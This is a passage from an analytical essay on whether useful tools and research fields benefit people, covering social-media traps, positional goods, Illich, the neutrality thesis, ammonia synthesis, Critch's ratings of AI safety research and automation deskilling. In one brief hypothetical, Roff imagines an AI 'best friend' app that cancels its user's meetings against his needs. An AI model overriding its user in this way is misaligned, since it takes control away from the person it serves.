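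The TikTok averages have the same pattern. If using TikTok is worth $55 more to students than going without it while others stay, and a campus with no TikTok is worth $24 more than using it, then going without it while others stay is $79 worse than a campus with no TikTok. Much of the $55 is what students would pay to avoid being left out.

A company can therefore raise demand by making life harder for people who don't buy its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone's green message bubbles, which mark out anyone texting from another kind of phone. If this embarrasses a teenager into asking for an iPhone, the iPhone has become more useful to him even though it works no better than before.

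These averages include people who gain. Students who join a platform when few others have joined presumably like it for itself, and 40 percent of TikTok users didn't put a negative value on having it. A ban would take something from them. The comparison also assumes that nothing replaces TikTok. Students who lost it might move to a similar app and be no better off.

### Parents and AI subscriptions

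Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for similar pressure among parents of teenagers. In two main experiments with about 2,000 parents, they asked what each would pay for a three-month subscription, worth $60, to an advanced AI model that their child could use for schoolwork without restrictions. Parents answered for several cases, with 20 to 80 percent of other teenagers in their area using AI. They would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60 percent, when 80 percent of the other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did.

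In the first experiment, the researchers told all the parents that AI helps students write while they are using it. They also told half the parents that high-school students who had used AI did nearly 20 percent worse on later maths tests without it. This warning changed what parents believed about AI but had almost no effect on what they would pay. However, it increased the share of parents who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI from 44 to 57 percent. In the second experiment, the researchers left out the information about benefits, and the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

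The researchers concluded that parents pay more for AI when other children use it because they worry about their own children falling behind. They also tested whether parents took AI's popularity as a sign of quality, and found that higher use by others didn't noticeably improve parents' opinion of AI or reduce their support for a ban.

This is weaker evidence of a trap than the social media experiment. The researchers asked parents whether they would prefer a ban, but not what they would pay for one. Most parents who weren't given the warning didn't want a ban. When asked why, only about 20 percent of those who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI mentioned falling behind, though this was the most common kind of answer. The experiments measured what parents wanted, and following their children's education for several years might give a different result.

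### Goods valued for rank

Whether someone falls behind depends on their rank, and only so many people can rank near the top. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that are worth having partly because other people don't have them. Examples are a house with the best view in town and a qualification that gets its holder to the front of a queue for jobs. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

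Suppose a tutor costs $500 and moves a child up two places in her class, so that two other children each move down one. If every family hires a tutor, the ranking stays roughly the same and each family has spent $500. Whether the families are worse off depends on how much they value what the children learned. Each family is $200 worse off if the learning is worth $300 to them, but $200 better off if it is worth $700, even if most parents hired the tutor only for the ranking.

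The American economist Robert Frank argued that competition of this kind leads people to spend too much on things others can compare and too little on things they can't. In a thought experiment from 2005, he asked people to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He said most people choose the smaller house, but when the choice is between four weeks' holiday where others have six and two weeks where others have one, most choose the longer holiday. So people may work overtime to buy bigger houses, and lose free time without improving their position relative to their neighbours.

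Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a survey about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of the people who had bought such goods for themselves, 44 percent said they would prefer a world without those brands, compared with 69 percent of people who owned none. The answers had no consequences for the respondents, and some owners may have been expressing regret about their own spending.

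A critic could say that some of these losses are only envy, and that nobody should have to live in a smaller house to spare the neighbours' feelings. The objection is fair when a neighbour minds someone's new kitchen. It is weaker when families compete for houses near a good school, because a child whose family doesn't get the house can't go to the school, whether or not his parents are envious.

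### Illich and the speed of a car

The Austrian social critic Ivan Illich thought that tools could defeat their own purpose once people used them too much. In *Energy and Equity* (1973), he argued that motors help people up to a certain level of power and harm them beyond it. He put the limit for traffic at 15 miles per hour and thought that higher speeds reduce equality and leave people with less time. He recommended travelling at the speed of a bicycle.

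Illich's best-known evidence is a calculation of a car's effective speed. He said that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car to travel 7,500 miles, which is about 4.7 miles per hour. The hours included driving, parking, and earning the money to pay for the car.

Even by this calculation, cars are faster than walking. Illich gave walking speed as three to four miles per hour, so covering the same distance on foot would take 1,875 to 2,500 hours, at least 275 more than by car. Cycling would be faster still. At ten miles per hour, a cyclist would cover the 7,500 miles in 750 hours, plus a few more to earn the price of the bicycle, but would have to ride about 20 miles every day.

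The result also depends on the driver's wage, because

true speed = miles / (hours in the car + yearly cost / hourly wage).

To use invented figures, suppose a car costs $7,500 a year and its owner spends 300 hours in it to travel 7,500 miles. Someone who takes home $10 an hour works 750 hours to pay for it and, counting those hours, travels at about 7 miles per hour. Someone who takes home $50 an hour works 150 hours and travels at about 17. This supports Illich's complaint that fast transport increases inequality, but it also means that no single figure is the true speed of a car.

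Because Illich's calculation measures only miles per hour, it also ignores what the car is for. A car may let its owner take a better-paid job, and the extra pay then offsets some of the hours he works to pay for the car. It can also take a sick child to hospital at night or bring home a week's shopping in the rain.

In another way the measure overstates the car's benefit, because it counts every mile as a gain. If most people drive, shops may move to the edge of town, and someone may drive five miles for bread she used to buy round the corner. Illich claimed that people in countries without a transport industry spent 3 to 8 percent of their time on traffic, compared with 28 percent in America, and still got where they wanted to go. If these figures are right, they support his view better than the speed of the car does.

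Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for an industry that leaves people no practical way to meet a need without its product. The first motorists gained time, and the local shops stayed where they were. Once the shops have moved away, a car is far more useful to each household, partly because it is so inconvenient not to have one. Buses may also run less often as they lose passengers, which gives the remaining passengers a reason to buy cars.

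This account of the car is plausible, but it doesn't establish a limit of 15 miles per hour. Illich's evidence that passenger travel grew a hundredfold within fifty years of the first railway doesn't show that people were worse off. Many may have used the train to visit relatives they would otherwise never have seen again.

### Telephones, vaccines and fire hoses

Widespread use can also make a thing better for everyone. A single telephone is useless, and each new owner gives all the others someone else to call. A buyer considers only the calls she will make and receive, so she doesn't count the benefit to other people when she decides what a telephone is worth to her. Bursztyn and colleagues mention ride-sharing and payment apps as modern examples.

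Demand for telephones and for TikTok can rise as more people use them. People often take such a rise as a sign that users benefit more, but it can also occur because going without the product has become worse. A student may be willing to pay more for TikTok once her friends join because it has become more fun, or because being without it has become lonelier.

One person's gain from a vaccine can be much smaller than the benefit to everyone. In a population with no immunity, one person with measles would infect about 15 others. If more than 14 in every 15 people are immune, or about 93 percent, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average and outbreaks die out. Where immunity is this high, a parent may gain very little by vaccinating one more child, since the child is unlikely to be exposed to the virus. But if all parents skipped the vaccine for this reason, measles would return.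 Asking parents what the vaccine is worth to them when everyone else has had it would therefore miss most of its benefit.

A vaccine can do harm when too few people get it. Rubella is usually mild in children, but it can severely damage a baby whose mother catches it during pregnancy. Greece began vaccinating children against it in the 1970s but for many years reached fewer than half of them. The virus spread less, so more unvaccinated girls grew up without catching it, and an epidemic in 1993 infected many pregnant women, whom higher coverage would have protected.

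A shared standard, like a telephone, becomes more useful as more people adopt it. When a large part of Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews came from other cities and found that many of their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. Each city's couplings had worked well enough for its own fires. A common size would hardly have helped with those, but it would have allowed the cities to help one another.

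### What happens to people who go without

These helpful cases differ from the traps in how other people's use affects someone who goes without. Suppose people judge their own good correctly and use a product because they are better off with it than without it, given how many others use it. If the others' use leaves a person without the product no worse off than if the product didn't exist, then the users must be better off than if it didn't exist. In symbols, if u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(0, X) ≥ u(0, 0), then u(1, X) > u(0, 0). People who choose not to use the product haven't lost anything either.

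High vaccine coverage makes unvaccinated children safer too, but partial rubella vaccination in Greece left some unvaccinated people worse off. Even in light traffic, drivers who take the link road in Braess's example crowd both narrow roads and slow down anyone who keeps to an old route.

A product that fails the condition may still do its users good, if they gain more from using it than they lose from others using it. With 1,000 drivers, someone who avoids Braess's link takes 55 minutes, compared with 50 on the old network, but those who use it take only 20. Mobile phones are probably another example. As people bought them, phone companies removed public telephones, which left people without a mobile worse off than before. But most owners would probably still choose the present over going back to public telephones. In a trap, the loss is larger than the gain. With 4,000 drivers, someone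 who avoids the link takes 20 minutes longer than on the old network, and using the link saves only five of them.

An AI subscription for schoolwork could be useful to each pupil and harmful to pupils together. If a college has a fixed number of places and admits the applicants with the best coursework, each pupil who subscribes makes it harder for the others to do without a subscription. But a girl's classmates lose nothing if she uses hers to learn Portuguese because she likes it.

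## Whether useful tools and research fields are thereby beneficial

Many useful things affect people who never use them. A gun affects the person it is pointed at, and a fertiliser can affect people who live downstream of the field. Step 4 of the argument extends each user's gain to everyone affected, so it has to hold for these people too. Toolmakers sometimes answer that users are responsible for such effects, and that a tool in itself is neither good nor bad.

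### The neutrality thesis

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this answer, known as the neutrality thesis, in a 2014 paper named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". He held that technological artifacts, objects people make to perform some function, do not contain values. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows.

1. If artifacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values by observing the artifacts.
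2. People can't identify values in that way.
3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defended the second premise against a famous example. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who planned the parkways on Long Island, had made the overpasses too low for buses to keep black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the beaches. Pitt asked his critics to point to the racism on the blueprint. The blueprint gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing about the height shows that it is a value. He also asked whose values an object would contain. A university president may see the football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

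Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, he argues that a value can be present even if people don't notice it, and that designs often work better when they go unnoticed. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, but few passers-by think about why the bars are there. Against the second, he points out that designers sometimes write their values down. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program, for example, list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. For other cases, he proposes that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features.

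Moses's overpasses would fail this test if he had kept them low to save money. Historians dispute Winner's story, but Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that Pitt's claim fails even if the story is false. Pitt claimed that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a merely possible racist overpass would refute him. Heyndels thinks Miller's criticism of the first premise fails, but agrees that the second is false. Pitt looked for values in a purely physical description of bricks and pavement. Such a description also omits the bricks' purpose, without which nobody could recognise them as an overpass. Researchers can find out what an artifact's makers intended it to do, and can then often say which values it serves.

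Heyndels seems to be right about this, but the argument from usefulness doesn't depend much on it. Leaded petrol poisoned people even though its makers presumably wanted only to stop engines from knocking. A sea dike protects the families behind it whether or not it "embodies" safety, as the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes say it does. Even if Pitt is right about values, he would therefore still have to admit that some tools do more harm than good.

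### Foreseeable uses

Makers choose between designs and can often foresee which uses and accidents each design will make more likely, even if, as a defender of neutrality could argue, the harm still depends on what users decide to do. For example, a nail gun that fires only when pressed against a surface is about as useful to a carpenter as one that can also fire into the air, and it is safer for people nearby.

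*On Guns and other Devices* gives the choice of gas for a refrigerator as an example of a decision that looks purely technical but can reveal a social choice in favour of conservation. Chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers once used, damage the ozone layer. The owner's milk stays cold with either these gases or their replacements, so her satisfaction can't show which are better for everybody else.

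Foreseeing how people will use a gun is harder. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. The gun made Canada feel like a superhero, and he knew that he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. A manufacturer can't tell which buyers will react as Canada did, but it can estimate how many will, and can sell fewer guns or sell them elsewhere.

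Heyndels warns that developers can use the neutrality thesis to avoid responsibility for what their products do. Joseph Story would not have accepted that excuse, since he told a jury that nobody could patent a new way to poison people. The excuse is more reasonable when a product has very many uses, because its maker is less able to predict what people will do with it. Scientists who do basic research may have no idea how their findings will be used.

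### Flexner and Hardy on useless knowledge

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, thought this ignorance was no reason to worry. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), he described a conversation with George Eastman, the camera manufacturer, who considered Guglielmo Marconi the most useful scientist in the world because of his work on radio. Flexner replied that Marconi's work had been inevitable and that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected them. He said neither man had cared whether his work was useful. Flexner believed that most of the great discoveries that eventually benefited mankind had come from curiosity.

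Flexner knew that armies also used science, and he blamed this on human folly, not on the scientists' intentions. But if Maxwell deserves credit for broadcasts that other people made possible, he should presumably also bear some of the blame for radio-guided bombs. Flexner's examples are also successes, and a fair test would include curious scientists whose work led nowhere. He admitted that much research would never find a use, but thought it was worth doing anyway because it freed the human spirit. That argument relies on the value of knowledge in itself.

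The English mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud that his work was useless. In 1915, he wrote that a science is called useful if its development "tends to accentuate the existing inequalities in the distribution of wealth" or directly promotes the destruction of human life. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he called this a rhetorical flourish and gave a calmer definition, that a useful science increases people's material well-being and comfort, even if only indirectly. The first definition treats usefulness as a kind of harm and the second as a kind of benefit, so neither easily fits a science that both harms and benefits people.

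Hardy took comfort in the harmlessness of his own subject, number theory. Nobody had found a use for it in war, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years. But in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a method of encryption based on prime numbers. A computer can multiply two very large primes in a moment, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. Anyone who has the product can encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for British intelligence, had found essentially the same method in 1973, and his employers kept it secret.

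Encryption based on number theory protects card payments and can protect military messages. Criminals also use it to lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays. Flexner could count these uses as another example of seemingly useless knowledge becoming useful, while Hardy would probably have been dismayed. Someone deciding in 1940 whether to fund number theory could not have predicted any of them.

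### Ammonia in fertiliser and explosives

With an older discovery, people can at least look at what happened. Plants need nitrogen, but most of them can't use the nitrogen in the air. In about 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a practical way to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, developed this method of making ammonia into an industrial process, and a factory began using it in 1913. Manufacturers use ammonia to make fertiliser. They also turn it into nitric acid, which they use to make explosives.

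Erisman, Sutton and colleagues estimated in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008) that fertiliser from this process was feeding 48 percent of the world's population, or more than three billion people. They also linked the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars, because it had become the basis of the world's ammunition supply. Fertiliser also causes pollution. Of about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen used in farming in 2005, people ate only 17 million tonnes in their food, and much of the rest escaped into the air and water.

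These figures count everyone whose food or death involved ammonia, including people whose lives would have gone much the same without it, so subtracting the deaths from the people fed would not give the benefit of ammonia. Before Haber, armies made explosives with nitrate from Chile, and many of the dead would probably have died in these wars anyway. And 48 percent of the population would not necessarily have starved, because farmers could have grown more beans and clover, which add nitrogen to the soil, and people could have eaten less meat.

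The population would also have grown more slowly, so some of the people ammonia now feeds would never have been born. Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist benefits them. Von Wright's test gives no clear answer for a person who would not have existed without ammonia.

The answer also depends on whether we judge the process or Haber's own work. If he had failed and another chemist had succeeded ten years later, the world would have lost fairly little food, because most of the growth in nitrogen fertiliser came after 1950. But the British navy had cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, and Erisman and colleagues think that ammonia from the process saved Germany from what might have been a quick defeat. This is uncertain, because Germany also had an older method of extracting nitrogen from the air. If they are right, the process may have done enormous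 good while its discovery in 1909 rather than 1919 did harm.

Flexner's remark that Marconi was inevitable raises the same issue. If somebody else would soon have made a discovery, the discoverer's contribution is only the effect of having it a few years earlier.

People who defend a new field often appeal to the record of technology as a whole. Schmidtz, in *Science, Technology, and Value*, says that people have overwhelming reason to approve of technological progress, even if they don't exactly trust it, because it has added decades to their lives. He adds that humanity could have blown itself up in 1962. Even a very good overall record would not show whether a particular field is beneficial.

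### Critch's ratings of AI research

Researchers have to make such comparisons in advance when they choose what to study. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He based each rating on what services people were likely to provide as a result of the research, and whether those services would help. He separately scored each area's educational value, meaning how much a researcher who cared about extinction could learn from it.

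| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (making systems work in new conditions) | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decisions and agency) | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | 8/10 | 6/10 |
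| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Critch gave robustness and preference learning low scores, even though both make AI more useful. He thought companies would mostly use robustness research to release products sooner. He expected them to use preference learning to make products people want to use and advertisements they want to click on. He gave interpretability a high score partly because, if researchers show that a company could explain its system's decisions, the company will find it harder to tell a government that this is impossible.

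Critch also scored how neglected each area was. Preference learning's score fell from 5/10 in 2015 to 1/10 in 2020, because advertisers had always wanted it. A scientist who joins or leaves such an area changes little, since others will do the work anyway.

Critch called his scores entirely subjective, and they measure only one kind of benefit, reducing the risk of extinction. Robustness research that helps a hospital's software read scans from a new machine could save many patients but would hardly affect that risk. So a score of 1/10 doesn't mean an area is useless or bad for people. But it is sensible to distinguish between what people can learn from a field and what they will do with its results for other kinds of benefit too. A chemist could learn a lot from studying nerve agents without wanting anyone to make better ones.

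### Research benefits and deployment benefits

Earlier that year, Critch and Krueger (2020) had drawn a related distinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, between the benefits of research and the benefits of deployment, which means putting systems to use. They imagine a breakthrough that lets one AI system serve one person very well. This would help later research, because scientists who understand one system and one user are better placed to study many systems and many users, but releasing the system may still do harm.

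Once such a system exists, its makers have reason to sell copies and competitors have reason to imitate it. Soon many systems serve people who want different things. Their designers tested them with one user at a time, so nobody has studied what happens when they interact. Each system could do what its own user wants and still leave the users collectively worse off, as happens to drivers on Braess's road network. Critch and Krueger give the example of 6 May 2010, when trading programs belonging to competing investors helped cause a sudden crash in American share prices.

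Critch and Krueger also describe a more hopeful view, that people will learn to coordinate their use of powerful systems as they have with other technologies. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol banning chlorofluorocarbons in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger don't predict which view is right. They recommend studying how many systems interact before it becomes urgent, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

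Large numbers also require each use to be much safer. Critch imagines people handing tasks to AI systems a million times. To be just 55 percent sure that none of these causes a disaster, they would have to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one, since

0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994.

The calculation treats the risks as independent. If all the systems shared one flaw, they might fail together or not at all, and the required figure would be lower. Either way, a thousand satisfied users are weak evidence that the millionth use will be safe.

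Critch and Krueger list possible side effects for every research direction they discuss, and say that leaving out directions with side effects would have produced "a very empty document". For research on AI systems that learn to serve a single user, the possible side effects include a race between developers to release their systems and the weakening of people's own abilities.

### Replies to Critch

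Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), was one of several researchers who disagreed with Critch in the discussion below his post. He questioned the claim that robustness research mainly brings products out sooner, suggesting that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company scores its product out of ten for reliability and for speed, and releases it when the total reaches 12. The product now scores 5 for each. If researchers raise its reliability to 7, the company releases it at once. Without their work, the company would have waited until the speed reached 7 and then released a product with a reliability of only 5. In this case, the research makes the released product more reliable as well as bringing it out sooner.

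Critch answered that reliability matters so much that companies in effect wait for a fixed level of it before release. If a company always waits for a reliability of 7, research changes only the release date. This disagreement is largely about facts, and a history of what companies released and when might help settle it. If Critch is right, the value of the research depends on whether an earlier release is good. He thought an earlier release was bad on the whole because it would give governments less time to agree on treaties, but patients waiting for a new diagnostic tool might disagree.

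Christiano also argued directly for alignment research. AI systems might competently do things that nobody wants, and developers can better prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do. A commenter called Nisan added that companies might release badly aligned systems anyway, and that better methods would make it easier for governments to forbid this. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended work close to preference learning on similar grounds. If a law required AI systems to be fair, for example, developers would need a way to train them to meet such a vague requirement.

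Critch replied to Christiano that making each person more powerful doesn't automatically make a society healthier. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, for instance by being transparent and visibly fair. Both could be right, since a system is dangerous if it ignores its user and may still be dangerous to others if it obeys. Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, said the choice between these problems depends on how hard each is, whether one must be solved first, and how bad it would be to solve only one, and Critch's scores don't settle those questions.

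Daniel Filan objected to the high value Critch gave to accountability. He argued that some demands for accountability are unjust, and that established companies can use regulation to keep out competitors. Research that makes such demands easier to meet would help the wrong people. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

Critch later extended his argument to safety research in general. He wrote that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who applies it and how. Interpretability, which he had rated highly, also helps developers understand their systems and so build more powerful ones faster. An AI system that always tells the truth can still help its user build a dangerous AI system.

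This sounds like the neutrality thesis, since Critch also attributes both the good and the harm to how a thing is used. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the one Heyndels fears. He tells researchers to study the people who will receive their ideas and predict what those people will do. In his scores, he also assumes that some areas are more likely than others to help, which a strict believer in neutrality could accept only as a claim about users.

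### What machine-learning papers value

Few researchers used to write about the harm their work might do. Critch and Krueger quote a group of computer scientists who complained in 2018 that their colleagues wrote only about the benefits of their work. The group compared this to doctors describing a treatment without its side effects, and wanted peer reviewers to require papers to discuss harms as well as benefits.

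*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, examines how 100 influential papers justified their research. The papers were published at two leading conferences in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They appealed most often to values such as performance, efficiency, novelty and generalisation, which means working well on new data. Only 15 percent explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed possible harm.

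A scientist may have good reasons for her work that she leaves out of a technical paper, and the paper can benefit people without stating those reasons. Maxwell's papers would also have scored badly. The figures also predate 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, so the 1 percent may not describe papers today.

Some of the same researchers later studied what people did with research results, which is closer to Critch's test. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, reported that the number of computer-vision papers linked to later surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The field grew a great deal over those decades, so this alone doesn't show that its research shifted towards surveillance. A patent also doesn't show whether anybody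 used the invention, or whether they used it more to catch burglars or dissidents.

### The meaning of "beneficial AI"

In 2017 a group of AI researchers and others agreed on a list of principles at Asilomar, California. The first is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". For *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) asked several experts about this principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin agreed with the aim but found the word "beneficial" unclear, and pointed out that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody. John Havens, who led an ethics project for an engineers' association, liked the word because it makes people say who will benefit. Von Wright's notion of benefit also requires saying who will benefit.

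The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that it is not acceptable for researchers to say they just make tools and others decide how to use them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, compared this attitude to that of an engineer who designs a bridge and lets someone else worry about whether it stays up. The comparison is slightly unfair to the toolmaker, because a bridge that falls down has failed at its purpose, while the harder cases in AI are systems that do exactly what their users ask.

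The political scientist Heather Roff criticised the phrase in January 2017 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. When she asked people in AI what they meant by aligning a system with human values, they usually said the user's values. She thought they really meant the user's preferences, and that satisfying these need not be beneficial. She imagined an app designed to be its user's best friend. It might cancel his meetings because he seems stressed, even though he needs to attend them. If he hated other people, it might learn to serve that preference too. Roff wanted such a system to understand other people's rights and to refuse some requests. She added that deciding whose preferences to include is a moral and political choice.

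Her alternative relies on objective values, such as life, freedom and privacy, which hold regardless of what anyone prefers. Philosophers disagree about whether such values exist, and those who accept them often disagree about what they require. Critch and Krueger avoided defining "beneficial" for a similar reason: people's preferences are vague, change over time and conflict. They thought it would be easier to agree on avoiding human extinction. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it leaves out most of what people hope for from AI, and a system could avoid causing extinction without doing anyone any good.

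A reader of Roff's post replied that real people's preferences already include the well-being of others, so an assistant that served its user too greedily would displease even the user. This is often true, and Hume would have agreed that nearly everyone has some sympathy for strangers, but that sympathy may be weaker than the wish for a good price. An assistant that knew Cicero's merchant perfectly might still have advised him not to tell the Rhodians about the other grain ships.

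## How delegation to machines changes people's own abilities

Plato's *Phaedrus* (here in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation) contains an early objection to step 5 of the argument, that what benefits people now will still benefit them once they have come to rely on it. In a story Socrates tells, the Egyptian god Theuth shows his inventions, including writing, to the king, Thamus, and promises that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the ability to invent an art is different from the ability to judge whether it helps or harms its users, and that Theuth is too fond of writing to judge it. He calls writing an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding", because people who trust in it will stop practising their memory and become forgetful.

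Thamus, the king in Plato's *Phaedrus* who objects that writing will weaken memory, could accept that writing is useful. A merchant who starts a list of his debtors still remembers who owes him money. Ten years later the list may be just as useful, but he may remember almost none of the debtors without it.

Thamus says someone other than the inventor should judge an invention, but it isn't obvious that users would judge any better. He expected readers to seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. If they seemed wise to themselves too, they would have praised writing for improving their minds.

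### How a convenience becomes a need

Someone who gets help with a task practises it less. Most skills weaken without practice, and a person whose skill has weakened has more reason to ask for help the next time.

Suppose Ruth can drive across her city from memory in 40 minutes. She starts using a navigation app, which gives her the same route and saves her only the effort of remembering it. Five years later she has forgotten the route and would take 60 minutes without the app. The app now saves her 20 minutes a trip, and she would pay a good deal to keep it. She needs it, in that she would be worse off without it, but her trip takes as long as it did before she had the app.

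As with TikTok, a user may become willing to pay more because going without has become worse, but in Ruth's case it has become worse because she has lost skill, not because of other people's choices. Mill trusted people to judge from present experience, but Ruth would be judging at a time when she no longer knows the city.

Dependence can leave a person better off. If the app had found a 25-minute route, Ruth would save 15 minutes over her old journey whenever it worked and lose 20 whenever it failed. She would save time overall as long as it worked on more than 57 percent of her trips (20/35 ≈ 0.57). Some people also depend on something that did not cause their need for it, as diabetics depend on insulin.

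Ruth once knew the way, but a driver who has used the app since her first lesson may never learn it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the word in its title for a novice who never becomes good at something, and "deskilling" for an expert who gets worse. A novice has no earlier performance to compare with, so she is less likely to notice that anything is missing.

### Bainbridge on automated plants

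In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers who consider human operators unreliable automate as much of a factory or cockpit as they can. This usually leaves the operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. Because something has normally gone wrong by then, they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice.

An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge warned that someone who has spent years watching a machine make the adjustments may be a beginner again. When the process starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last adjustment. He also doesn't have a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before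 their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers may try to keep operators alert by having them write down readings, but people can do this without noticing what the readings are.

Bainbridge's remark about the first generation of automated plants bears most directly on step 5. Former manual operators monitored these plants, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a plant's good record in its first ten years is partly due to people who learned the work before automation, and would be a poor guide to its performance over the next thirty.

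In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unanticipated faults, so she wanted training to cover general strategies too. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

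Automation may still do more good than harm. If a machine runs a plant better than people do and rarely fails, the owners may gain more from normal operation than they lose in a badly handled emergency. If the plant can shut itself down cheaply, it may not need a skilled operator for emergencies. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and in some nuclear reactors faults develop too fast for anyone to respond.

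### Doctors looking for polyps

Researchers have used colonoscopy to measure the loss of a skill in real work. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to find and remove growths in the bowel called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

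This was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or season between the two periods may have contributed to the fall. The fall remained, however, when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

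| Procedures in which doctors found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped the rise would last after they removed the system, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found neither a lasting gain nor a loss. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures and working without it in others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors' skill might therefore recover if they stopped using AI, but that would be of little help to a hospital that intends to keep it.

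The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from about 28 percent to about 23, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also did no better with AI than before, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been unenthusiastic about it. Doctors who ignore a tool keep practising their own skills, so the trial provides little evidence about those who rely on it. Among the less experienced, what they learned in the meantime may hide any loss, since on average their last phase came about a year and a half after their first, and three of them performed 25 procedures or fewer in that phase.

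Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall in the three years after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than AI.

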